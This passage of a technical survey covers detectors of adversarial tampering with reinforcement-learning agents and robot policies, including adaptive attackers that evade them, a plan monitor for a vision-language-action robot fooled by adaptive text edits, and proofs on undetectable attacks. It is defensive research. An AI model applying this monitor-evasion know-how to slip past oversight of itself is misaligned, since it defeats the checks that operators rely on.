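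| Height from a radar on the ground, while the agent gets a false height | no | yes | no |

In practice, a detector usually reads the agent's own observation feed, so its inputs are only assumed to be true. An attacker who alters the feed gives false values to both the detector and the agent. Tests with stronger gravity or a heavier robot change the environment but leave the observations accurate. High scores in these tests therefore show that a detector can recognise unusual physics, but not that it can recognise false observations.

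Nasvytis and colleagues point out that changing the observations can also turn a fully observable task into a partially observable one. If an attacker adds an unknown amount to the height reading, the eight readings no longer determine when the lander will touch the ground. PEDM still predicts as if they did, because it was trained on clean data, where the readings were sufficient.

More variables are therefore not always better. The radar measures only one variable, height, but its reading of 0.5 obviously conflicts with the 0.8 in the agent's feed. Seven more readings from the tampered feed might add nothing if the attacker has made them consistent with the false height.

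What a detector can catch also depends on where it connects to the system. If an attacker alters the data between the sensor and the agent, a detector attached to the sensor receives the true readings and raises no alarm while the agent acts on false ones. A detector attached just before the agent receives the false readings and may flag them. Comparing the readings at both points would reveal this attack immediately, but would not reveal an attack on the sensor itself.

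### One detector for many agents

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) argue in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that sending every agent's data to one central detector takes a lot of resources. Ten agents that each receive colour images of 84 by 84 pixels would have to send 211,680 numbers in total at every step.

A joint model of the agents also grows quickly. The covariance matrix for one lander's eight readings has 36 distinct entries, and the one for ten landers has 3,240. MDX fits one Gaussian per action, so a joint model of ten landers with four actions each would need more than a million Gaussians, one for each combination of actions. The central computer could avoid this by running a separate detector for each lander. The total model size would then grow only in proportion to the number of landers, but each detector would ignore any evidence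 from the other landers.

A central alarm doesn't necessarily identify the compromised agent. *BARD-MARL* therefore gives each agent its own suspicion score. In its controlled experiments, the number of agents it flags depends on an assumed share of compromised agents. An operator who used the same rule would flag agents even when there was no attack. For real use, the paper suggests applying a threshold to the scores.

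The alternative is for each agent to monitor itself, but this fails if the attacker controls the agent's actions. The agent's internal signals stay normal because its policy still makes the right decision. If the attacker replaces the lander's command to fire the main engine with "do nothing", a transition detector could show at the next step that the craft hadn't slowed down, provided the next reading is accurate. An attacker who also controls the sensor can falsely report that the craft slowed down.

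### Agents that predict one another's actions

Kazari and colleagues let the other agents do the checking. Each agent uses its own observations to predict what a teammate will do, and then compares the prediction with the teammate's actual action. The predictor is a recurrent network trained on 20,000 normal episodes. It assigns a probability $p_l(a)$ to every action $a$ that the teammate could take at step $l$. If the teammate takes action $a_l$, the score over the last $w$ steps is

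$$c_t=\frac1w\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t}\ln\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)}$$

This is a normality score, so lower values are more suspicious. It is 0 if the teammate always takes the most likely action. Dividing by the highest probability prevents false alarms when the observer is unsure. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.30 and the teammate takes one with 0.25, that step contributes only −0.18.

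A single-agent detector has no separate view of the situation, so it can miss a false observation. Suppose the lander is at height 0.5 but receives a false reading of 0.8, and therefore leaves its engine off. A detector that uses the same false reading predicts this action, so the score is 0. A second craft flying alongside can see that the lander is low. Its detector might give "fire the main engine" a probability of 0.90 and "do nothing" only 0.05. The same formula then gives a score of ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ −2.9, which indicates that something is wrong.

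The observer also doesn't need to know how the attack works. A false observation and a replaced command look the same to the observer if they lead to the same wrong action. The 2023 experiments tested both kinds of attack on one member of a team. In the observation attack, the attacker first learned which actions would hurt the team most and then computed perturbations that made the victim take them.

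| Task | Team size | AUROC, false observations | AUROC, replaced actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II battle, 2s3z | 5 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| StarCraft II battle, MMM | 10 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Tag, where hunters chase a prey | 3 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Foraging for food on a grid | 5 | 0.873 | 0.979 |

These figures come from comparing whole episodes with and without an attack, so they can't be set directly against the per-step results for PEDM and similar detectors. In the larger StarCraft battle, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average in episodes of up to 150, with almost no false alarms. In Tag, the agents' first few actions are nearly random, so all five possible actions look about equally likely and the score stays close to 0 with or without an attack.

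Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers to do as much damage as possible while keeping their expected scores normal. In most tasks, attacks that were harder to detect did less harm, because the victim had to behave more like its usual self. The exception was foraging, where one attack did as much damage as an unrestricted one, yet the observers detected it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for the agents to judge one another, or that the task may require such precise teamwork that a small deviation ruins it.

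The number of predictors is another drawback. If every agent watches every other, a team of ten needs 90 predictors. An alarm from any one of them counts, so false alarms can add up. If each predictor independently gave a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes, about 60% of clean episodes would contain at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, because observers of the same teammate share much of their information.

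### Continuous actions and a test of self-monitoring

The 2023 method needs a list of possible actions, which a robot that sets motor forces doesn't have. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a Gaussian distribution over the teammate's next action. With predicted mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score of an action $a$ is

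$$z=-\tfrac12(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

The score is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the prediction is right, the average score is $-d/2$ for an action with $d$ dimensions, whatever the situation. In Multiwalker, where five two-legged robots carry a package together and each action has four dimensions, the expected average is −2 and the measured average was −2.010. The detector can use CUSUM because this average is fixed. It keeps one running total for scores that are too low and another for scores that are too high. It tracks high scores because a teammate that always takes exactly the predicted action is also behaving unusually.

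Against an attacker trained to reduce the team's reward, the AUROC was 0.993 to 0.999 in four tasks. Sharing one predictor among all the observers of a teammate hardly changed the AUROC, and ten agents then need ten networks instead of as many as 90. Sharing requires the agents' observations to have the same format and a similar structure. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a central detector may still be necessary if one agent's observations reveal little about another's.

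The paper describes the attacks that escaped detection as having very limited impact, but this understates the impact of at least one. In Multiwalker, small computed changes to the victim's actions lowered the team's reward from −12.7 to −42.7, a drop about a third as large as the one caused by the strongest attack. The detector's AUROC against these changes was only 0.674.

The same paper contains a rare direct test of self-monitoring, in which each agent used an adapted version of MDX to check its own observations while an attacker controlled one agent's actions. Against the strongest attack, MDX reached an AUROC of 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in a version of Tag with continuous actions, compared with 0.996 and 0.993 for the detector that predicts teammates' actions. When the attacked agent acted at random, MDX did no better than guessing in either task, although the team's reward in Multiwalker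 fell from −12.7 to −75.6.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MDX, which needs a separate Gaussian for each action. To apply it to continuous actions, the team divided every dimension into three levels, giving 81 possible actions in Multiwalker and 243 in Tag, so many of the Gaussians may have had little data. All the attacks also replaced actions, while MDX was designed to detect abnormal observations. Its low scores are evidence against relying on self-monitoring when an attacker controls the motors, but they don't show how well MDX would detect false sensor readings in the same robots.

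## Tests against attackers who know the detector

An attacker who has studied a detector can choose false readings that it won't flag. In the earlier two-reading example, adding 2 standard deviations to the lander's height set off the Mahalanobis alarm, but an attacker who knew the threshold could add only 1.07 and avoid it. A test that used only the larger change would show perfect detection, even though the detector misses the smaller one.

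A security test needs an adaptive attacker. Keeping the detector secret is a weak substitute because researchers publish most designs, and anyone who can record clean data can train a similar detector to practise on.

### Ten image detectors in 2017

Much of the early evidence comes from image classification, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that a network mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten recent detectors of such pictures against three attackers. The first did not know a detector existed, the second knew the type of detector and how it was trained, and the third had the trained detector itself.

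The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Six were much weaker than their designers believed even against an attacker who ignored them, partly because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker with full knowledge evaded it every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. An attacker who had only a self-made copy, trained on different pictures, succeeded 98% of the time.

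One of the ten detectors applied a kernel density estimate to the activations of a late layer. On small colour photographs, the altered picture scored as more normal than the original in 80% of cases, even though the attacker had not tried to evade the detector. The detector worked better on handwritten digits, where an attacker who knew about it needed alterations almost twice as large, enough for people to begin to notice them. MDX also scores late-layer features, but with a different formula, so it may have the same weakness, but this result does not show that it does.

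Another detector happened to work on the digits because the edges of these pictures are almost always black, and typical attacks changed those edges. On the colour photographs, it found no difference between altered and original pictures.

### What a fair test has to state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such experiments, asks researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Capabilities include both what the attacker can reach and how far the attacker may change it. For the lander, the choices might look like this:

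| The test must state | Easy for the defender | Hard for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker does not know that a detector exists | The attacker has a copy of the detector and its threshold |
| Access | One height reading | All eight readings and the policy network |
| Limit on changes | At most 0.05 per reading | Any value the sensor could report |
| Aim | Change one action | Crash the lander before any alarm |

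A detector may pass the easy test and fail the hard one, so a detection rate means little without these four details. It also needs a false alarm rate beside it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists reporting false alarm rates among Carlini and Wagner's recommendations, along with testing with strong attacks and on more than one dataset.

According to the checklist, adaptive attacks should also do better than all others. An attacker who knows the detector can always use an attack that ignores it, so the extra knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker. If adaptive attacks do worse than attacks that ignore the detector, the attacker's search has failed and the test is weak.

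A single failed search for an attack is poor evidence that a defence is secure. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen defences. The researchers read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses, designed an attack around them, and revised it as they learned from each attempt. They concluded that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the techniques were worthless.

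### Detect-and-denoise: attackers who did worse with more knowledge

Xiong and colleagues gave their adaptive attackers access to both the network that flags false observations and the one that repairs them. The attackers still had to keep each reading within a fixed distance of its true value, and they still aimed for a low total reward. The table compares each result with that of the same kind of attack made without knowledge of the defence. A negative number means the knowledge helped the attacker.

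| Robot and policy | Largest change in action | Lowest estimated value | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Planned sequence of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | +63% | +6% | +17% | +4% |
| Hopper, PPO | −16% | −18% | −12% | −11% |
| Walker2d, TD3 | +19% | +10% | 0% | +5% |
| Walker2d, PPO | +12% | −18% | −16% | +17% |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | −14% | +6% | +8% | +3% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | −23% | +10% | +17% | +20% |
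| Ant, TD3 | −28% | −17% | −14% | −18% |
| Ant, PPO | −24% | +40% | +11% | −22% |
| Humanoid, TD3 | +9% | +28% | −3% | −6% |
| Humanoid, PPO | +28% | +23% | +1% | +6% |

The reward rose in 23 of the 40 cases and fell in 16. Chance may explain some of the small rises, but not a rise of 63%. By the checklist's standard, this test is weak, because in more than half of the cases the attacker would have done better by ignoring the defence.

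It is more cautious to use the lower of the two rewards for each attack. The worst reward across the four attacks then drops by 6% to 17% for four of the ten policies and stays the same for the other six. A better search might find larger losses.

Xiong and colleagues give two reasons why some rewards rose. The policy and the detector both draw random numbers, so they respond a little differently each time, and the attacker has to fool both at once. However, the paper describes the attacker's aim inconsistently. In the main text, the attacker tries to make the detector miss the false observation, but in the appendix formula, the attacker tries to push the detector's reconstruction away from the true observation. The paper gives no detection rates for these attackers, so it is unclear how often they avoided detection.

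### The curvature test loses about a quarter of its detections

The adaptive test by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen is more convincing because the informed attackers did clearly better than the uninformed ones. The informed attackers knew how the curvature test works and had access to the policy network. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen searched widely for the best attack settings but kept only those that preserved at least 90% of the attack's effect on the agent's play.

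The table shows the share of manipulated screens that each detector caught while falsely flagging 1% of clean screens. Both attackers used versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The random-noise test is the simpler detector from the same paper.

| Game | Curvature test, unaware attacker | Curvature test, informed attacker | Random-noise test, unaware attacker | Random-noise test, informed attacker |
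|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pong | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Boxing | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Robotank | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| RiverRaid | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Alien | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The curvature test's average score fell from 0.86 to 0.63. Even the 38% detection rate in Seaquest could be useful against a sustained attack. If the steps were independent, five manipulated screens in a row would set off at least one alarm 91% of the time. But false alarms on 1% of clean screens would be too frequent for an operator to react to every one.

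An attacker who accepts less damage could probably evade detection more often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that harder-to-detect perturbations were also less likely to change the agent's action. They connect this to their proof about curvature, but the proof doesn't directly cover an attacker who also tries to lower the test's score.

Their first adaptive attack used an approach that had already defeated an earlier image detector. In six games, it reduced that detector's detection rate to under 2%, while the curvature test still caught 86% to 99%. If they had tested only this attack, the curvature test would have looked almost immune, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of attack.

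### Does randomness protect the detector?

A random detector gives the same observation a slightly different score each time, so an attacker can't be certain of passing. Suppose the alarm threshold is 10 and scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2. Without the randomness, a false observation with a score of 9.9 would always pass. With it, an observation that averages 9.9 passes only 52% of the time, and one that averages 7 passes 93% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing 100 independent checks, the attacker has to keep the average score down to about 3.9.

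So randomness can force the attacker to leave a safety margin, which agrees with Carlini and Wagner's point that randomness can increase the size of the change an attack needs. But genuine observations have to pass the same random check. If the designers want equally few false alarms, the average clean score must also be about 3.9 or lower, and an attack that reaches that level is no more likely to be flagged than a clean observation.

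Randomness also makes a good attack harder to compute, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. One of the ten image detectors used dropout and measured how much the network's answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to how they had set up the attack, changed their approach, and eventually defeated this detector along with the other nine.

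Randomness didn't visibly help the random-noise test in the Atari experiments either. The test lost 41% of its average detection rate once the attacker accounted for the noise, while the curvature test, which uses no randomness, lost 26%. The two tests measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The many rises in reward under attack on detect-and-denoise are better explained by the attackers' search failing than by a strong defence. A fairer test would give the attackers enough computing time to allow for the randomness, and any protection that remained would be real. Until someone runs that test, the 28% is best read as the largest loss these attackers caused, and other attackers might cause more.

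### A monitor that reads a robot's plan

Some newer robot policies take a camera image and a written instruction and output arm movements. These vision-language-action models learn largely from recorded demonstrations, unlike the agents discussed so far, but their monitors face the same problem. Some write a short plan before they act. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested whether a monitor could use this plan to detect tampering.

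Their monitor, a plan-action consistency check, mainly checks whether the plan mentions the object named in the instruction. It also scores the direction of movement, the gripper's state and whether the text is well formed. The attackers manipulated either the plan's text or the camera image.

| Manipulation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Simple change to the plan's text | 0.996 |
| Adaptive change to the text | 0.493 |
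| Adaptive change aimed at more parts of the score | 0.259 |
| Gradient-based image perturbations | 0.55–0.69 |
| Random noise on the image | 0.46–0.63 |

The adaptive change lowered the robot's success rate by 8 percentage points, as much as the simple one did. But the share of manipulated runs that the check flagged fell from 98.9% to 5.5%, slightly below its false alarm rate of 6.3%. With an AUROC of 0.259, the check usually scored manipulated plans as more normal than clean ones. Nearly all of its accuracy had come from matching the object, so an attacker who got around that part faced little further risk of detection.

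The image perturbations evaded the check even though they weren't designed to. A false image affects both the plan and the action, so the two can still agree, just as the lander's action agrees with its false height.

Trinh and colleagues then combined the plan check with the Mahalanobis distance between the robot's actions and those in clean runs. Image perturbations had reduced the robot's success rate to 49.8%. Letting an alarm stop the robot lowered this to 48.8% with the plan check alone and 42.2% with an equal mix of the two signals. Trinh and colleagues emphasise that no mix raised the success rate, but the scoring rule made an increase impossible. Stopping the robot could turn a success into a failure, but it could not turn a failure into a success.

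The equal mix flagged about 40% of the attacked runs that would have failed anyway, compared with about 6% for the plan check alone, but it also stopped 8.5% of clean runs. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a robot that could injure someone, but not for one whose worst failure is dropping a tomato.

These figures come from tests with an attacker who ignored the monitor. When the attacker accounted for the action signal, the mixed monitor's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.67 in one group of tasks and from 0.90 to 0.79 in another. Trinh and colleagues have not yet tested an attacker who adapts to both signals.

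In their study, the mixed monitor appeared to be 24.6 percentage points better when the plan check used an uncalibrated threshold, but that threshold had stopped the robot in 40% to 67% of clean runs. When both monitors were set to target false alarms in 8% of clean runs, the mixed monitor performed worse.

### Detectors without an adaptive test in their own papers

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) found that PEDM caught ordinary attacks almost every time but rarely flagged manipulations kept statistically close to normal. *PolicyGuard* lost little accuracy against an attacker who never had the final detector. In Kazari and colleagues' foraging task, agents that watched their teammates detected one harmful attack only about a fifth of the time.

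Tekgul and colleagues introduced AD³, which monitors the order of an agent's actions. They list evading known detectors among an attacker's goals, but none of their five attacks was designed to evade AD³. They concede that tampering less often could evade it. This would also make the attack less effective, but they did not measure by how much. They left to future work attackers who use only a few false observations to steer the agent into one particular situation. AD³'s perfect scores in Pong therefore apply only to sustained attacks by someone unaware of the detector.

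The same paper retests visual foresight, the 2017 detector that predicts the next game screen. As in the original tests, the attackers did not know about the detector. In Pong, the protected agent lost every game against two of the four reusable perturbations but won every game against perturbations computed separately for each screen. Tekgul and colleagues used their own rebuilt version of the detector, and they note that its performance also depends on the alarm threshold. An attacker who knew about the detector could presumably do at least as much damage.

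BehaviorGuard also has no adaptive test yet. The original experiments on UBOOD, PEOC, DEXTER and the detectors by Danesh and Fern and by Prashant and colleagues involved no attacker. An operator who wants to use one of these detectors for security would have to find a later adaptive test or run one.

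## Limits on what any detector can tell from the agent's record

Adaptive tests compare particular detectors with particular attackers, so a better detector or a better attacker can overturn any result. But some limits apply to every detector that relies on the agent's record of observations and actions. If an attack barely changes how likely each possible record is, no detector can reliably identify the attack from the record.

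### Two explanations for the same record

A detector has to choose between two hypotheses: the record came from normal operation, or it came from an attack. Let $P_0(h)$ be the probability of record $h$ in normal operation and $P_1(h)$ its probability under a given attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AD³ applies to pairs of actions, can also compare whole records:

$$D(P_0\Vert P_1)=\sum_h P_0(h)\,\ln\frac{P_0(h)}{P_1(h)}$$

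The divergence is 0 if the attack leaves every probability unchanged, and it grows as the two distributions move apart.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give a one-decision example. The environment is in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3. The agent sees the state and chooses an action, for an expected reward of 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers this to 0, but the agent then sees A twice as often as it should, and the divergence is (1/3) ln(1/2) + (2/3) ln 2 ≈ 0.23 nats. The attacker can instead always lie in state A and lie half the time in state B. The agent then sees A 1/3 of the time and B 2/3 of the time, as usual, so the divergence is 0. Its expected reward is 1/6, so concealing the attack perfectly reduces the damage by only a sixth.

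The second attacker has to lie at random. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) reached a similar result for attacks on an agent's commands. It replaced its measure of detectability with a simpler upper bound, and the best attack under that bound was randomised.

The limit on detectors comes from a standard result in information theory. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, used it to ask how well a prison warden could spot hidden messages in ordinary letters. No processing of the data can increase the divergence. A detector may compute anything it likes, but in the end it sorts records into "alarm" and "no alarm", and this is a form of processing too. If $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate and $\delta$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, then

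$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\delta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\delta}\;\le\;D(P_0\Vert P_1)$$

Suppose the divergence is 0.05 nats and the detector flags 3% of clean records. With a detection rate of 11.7%, the left side of the inequality is 0.03 ln(0.03/0.117) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.883) ≈ −0.041 + 0.091 = 0.050. A higher detection rate would push the left side above 0.05, so no such detector can catch more than about 12% of these attacks.

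| Divergence in nats | Highest possible detection rate with 3% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 96% |

At zero divergence, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. A detector that flags 3% of clean flights also flags 3% of attacked ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. If an operator tolerates no false alarms, the highest possible detection rate at a divergence of 0.05 nats is $1-e^{-0.05}$, or 4.9%.

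Longer records help the detector because the divergences of independent flights add up. If an attacker tampers with every flight and each adds 0.05 nats, the total is 1 nat after 20 flights and 3 nats after 60. Cachin also cites Stein's lemma, which implies that in this example the share of attackers missed by the best possible test eventually falls tenfold with every 46 additional flights. An attacker who tampers with only one flight avoids this accumulation.

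### Why real detectors stay below the limit

The best possible test compares the probability of the agent's record with and without an attack, so running it requires knowing the attack. Detectors trained only on clean data can perform much worse than this test, even when the divergence between the two distributions of records is large.

The inequality also doesn't account for computing time. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task in which every natural input contains a bit and an encrypted copy of it. The attacker pairs the encrypted bit with a random one, so the two don't match in half of the attacker's inputs. The divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per input, and anyone with the key would need only a few inputs to detect the attack. Without the key, a detector would have to break the encryption, so no detector with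 realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing. Sensor readings don't normally contain encrypted bits, but the example shows that a large divergence doesn't guarantee a practical detector.

The inequality is sometimes very loose. Suppose an attack never produces a kind of record that makes up 0.1% of clean flights, and leaves the relative proportions of all other records unchanged. The divergence is then infinite, so the inequality does not rule out perfect detection. But no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than 0.1 percentage points.

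### An attacker who learns by watching

An attacker who simulates false flights needs a perfect simulator to reach zero divergence. An attacker who has to learn the environment by watching it will make mistakes, which may be detectable. Rani and Franceschetti worked out how large the mistakes must be for Bellman Deviation Detection to guarantee an alarm.

Rani and Franceschetti describe an attacker who works in two phases. In the first, the attacker only watches, and builds a model of the system by counting how often each next state follows each combination of state and action. In the second, the attacker cuts the agent off from the true readings and reports next states drawn from the model, while steering the real system somewhere else. Rani and Franceschetti prove that building the model by counting minimises the expected squared error that their detector could detect.

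The detector averages $d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s')$ for each state-action pair. Its alarm threshold is $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, the largest average that errors of up to $\epsilon$ in the agent's value estimates can cause when the readings are true.

False readings add another term to the average:

$$\varphi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big]\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

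Here $p$ is the true probability of the next state, $\hat p$ is the attacker's estimate, and $V^*$ is the true value under the best policy. The term $\varphi$ is the attacker's modelling error, measured in value. The agent's errors may partly cancel it, but by no more than $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. The average is therefore certain to exceed the threshold if

$$|\varphi|>2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition, because the agent must know the values better than the attacker knows the environment. With $\gamma=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the alarm threshold is 0.14 and the modelling error must exceed 0.28.

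Their test environment, a random walk with eleven positions from −5 to 5, gives an idea of how large 0.28 is. The agent tries to step left, stay or step right. It lands where it intended 60% of the time, one position off 30% and two positions off 10%. The reward falls from 5 at the centre to 0 at either end, where the walk stops.

Suppose the agent is at the centre and tries to stay there. The attacker's model gives this a 50% chance of success, which is ten percentage points too low, and assigns those ten points to the two neighbouring positions. If the reward depends on the position reached, the reward at a neighbouring position is 1 lower. The future value is the same, because a step back towards the centre has the same possible outcomes as trying to stay at the centre. The modelling error is therefore 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, well below 0.28. The condition would hold only if the attacker's model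 misplaced more than 28 percentage points of probability in this way.

Intermittent tampering dilutes the average further. If the attacker is active a share $\nu$ of the time, the condition becomes $\nu|\varphi|>2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. For an attacker who tampers a quarter of the time, the modelling error must exceed 0.28/0.25 = 1.12. In the example, moving the entire 60% to the neighbouring positions would produce an error of only 0.6. If the attacker tampers for a fixed number of steps and then stops, $\nu$ approaches 0 as the record grows, and the guarantee no longer applies.

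The guarantee also depends on the attacker's smallest modelling error across all pairs of state and action, since the agent might visit any of them. An end position of the walk always leads to itself, so an attacker who has watched one step there for each action models it perfectly. The smallest error is then 0, and the theorem's condition fails. The detector may still raise an alarm, because it needs only one large average, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

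### How long each side has to learn

The attacker's modelling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the time spent watching. The agent's value error shrinks at the same rate with training time. If the attacker watches four times as long, the modelling error halves, so the agent has to halve its own error, which takes four times as much training. Rani and Franceschetti conclude that the agent's required learning time $t_a$ grows in proportion to the attacker's learning time $t_b$:

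$$t_a\;\propto\;t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

The fraction is about 9 at $\gamma=0.4$ and almost 4 million at $\gamma=0.99$, the value for the lander. The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so these aren't numbers of steps. But relative to the attacker's learning time, a task with a long horizon may require over 400,000 times as much training as one with a short horizon.

In a single run on the walk, the agent trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker watched one episode. The largest average stayed below the threshold when there was no attack and settled above it during an attack. The researchers then ran 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. A straight line separated the combinations in which the agent usually detected the attack from those in which it usually did not, as the formula predicts. They reported detection rates for these trials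 but not false alarms.

The proof of the linear relation uses the attacker's typical error in place of its smallest error. When there are many state-action pairs, an attacker will model some of them unusually well by chance, so a strict guarantee for every pair would probably need more training than the formula gives.

*Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) considers it reasonable to assume that the agent has the advantage over the attacker, because operators usually have much longer to tune a controller than an attacker has to watch it. The assumption fails if the attacker steals the manufacturer's simulator, or if the environment is public, as *Lunar Lander* is.

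### What the guarantees assume

Besides a finite number of states, Bellman Deviation Detection needs records long enough for its averages to converge. At the centre of the walk, single values of $d$ have a standard deviation of about 0.73, even without noise in the rewards. It takes about 245 visits to a state-action pair to bring three standard errors down to the threshold of 0.14, and the walk has 33 such pairs. An operator also has to supply an upper estimate of $\epsilon$ without knowing the true values. An estimate that is too high makes the detector miss more attacks, and one that is too low causes false alarms.

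The model allows rewards to contain random noise, even with infinite variance, as long as the noise averages out to zero. But it assumes that the recorded reward always fits the reported next state, not the true one. This excludes cases where the agent receives its rewards through a channel that the attacker can't reach. In those cases, a reward of 0 at a reported position in the centre would reveal the attack.

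Rani and Franceschetti also state a lower bound for all detectors, which is that a detector's learning time must grow at least as fast as the attacker's. But their proof assumes that reliable detection requires the information advantage condition, which comes from their own algorithm, so the proof doesn't rule out better detectors of another kind.

In the walk, for example, an agent that tries to stay at the centre lands on −1 and 1 with a probability of 15% each. Suppose the attacker's model never reports −1 and reports 1 twice as often. The two positions have the same reward and the same value, so $\varphi$ is 0 and Bellman Deviation Detection can't detect the change. A program that counts positions would detect it quickly, because the chance of never landing on −1 in 50 genuine attempts is about one in 3,400.

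A limit that holds for every detector has to come from the divergence between the true and the reported transitions. If the attacker has watched a state-action pair with $k$ possible outcomes $n$ times, the divergence per visit is typically about $(k-1)/(2n)$ nats, provided the attacker has seen every outcome. With five outcomes and 1,000 observations, this is 0.002 nats. An attack would have to last about 1,500 visits to accumulate the 3 nats needed for 96% detection with 3% false alarms. This limit applies even to a detector that knows the environment perfectly.

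Other researchers have proved similar limits for simpler systems. *Learning-based attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2018) bounds the attacker's chance of deceiving the controller of a system with a single state variable. The bound holds for any control policy and any learning method the attacker uses.

### Is it easier to detect a false observation than to withstand it?

For small changes to images, Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the ability to notice a false observation is closely tied to the ability to act correctly on it, which here means labelling the image correctly. Suppose a classifier that can reject images labels a clean image correctly and, for every change of size up to $\epsilon$ (here a distance between images), either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. The proof converts it into a classifier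 that never rejects and still labels the image correctly after any change up to $\epsilon/2$.

The new classifier runs the old one on the received image and uses its label if the old one accepts the image. Otherwise, it searches for an image within $\epsilon/2$ of the received one that the old classifier accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the true image lies within this distance. The image it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the true one, since both are within $\epsilon/2$ of the received image, and the old classifier never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of the true image. In coding theory, the same argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

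The search could be far too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit classifiers' robustness more than a lack of computing time does. He also proved the reverse: a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector for changes up to $\epsilon$.

The result helps check whether a claimed detection rate is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One of the 12 was the 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues, from which MDX takes its Gaussians. The results claimed for the 2018 detector implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy for changes of up to 10/255 of the brightness range, while the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attackers,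 and later attacks broke several of them.

The argument also applies to policies that choose from a list of actions based on one observation, because the action can serve as the label. Suppose a detector protects the lander against height errors of up to 0.2, the true height is 0.5 and the right action is to fire the main engine. The attacker reports 0.6 and the detector rejects it. The new policy then searches between 0.5 and 0.7 for a reading the detector accepts. Any such reading is within 0.2 of the true height, so the protected policy must respond to it by firing the engine, and the new policy does the same.

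A lander moves continuously from states that call for one action to states that call for another. Suppose the policy switches the engine on below a height of 0.6, and an attacker reports 0.61 when the true height is 0.59. Both heights are ordinary, so a detector that sees only the height must either accept the false reading or reject genuine readings of 0.61. Perfect protection is impossible near such a boundary, though a slightly late engine burn may do little harm. Tramèr's definition counts every wrong label as a failure, but in control a wrong action should be judged by how much reward the agent loses.

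The proof also requires a single correct answer. A walking robot can often choose among many good motor forces, so two different actions don't imply that one is wrong. Gluch and colleagues had the same problem in a related proof for classifiers. Their defence flags an input when two models disagree, which indicates an error only if there is one right label. They don't know whether the result extends to tasks with several valid answers.

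The argument also doesn't cover replay, because an old observation can be arbitrarily far from the true one. It doesn't cover patches either, because patch size is not a proper distance. For example, two screens may each differ from a third by a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, one in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right, but a single patch that turns one of the two into the other has to cover the whole screen. A detector that checks transitions uses a history that depends on the agent's earlier actions, and the proof covers only single inputs. For policies, the result therefore mainly concerns small changes to one observation where one action is clearly right. There, a claim to detect nearly all changes up to a certain size deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to withstand changes half that size.

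### Adding a sensor or changing the system

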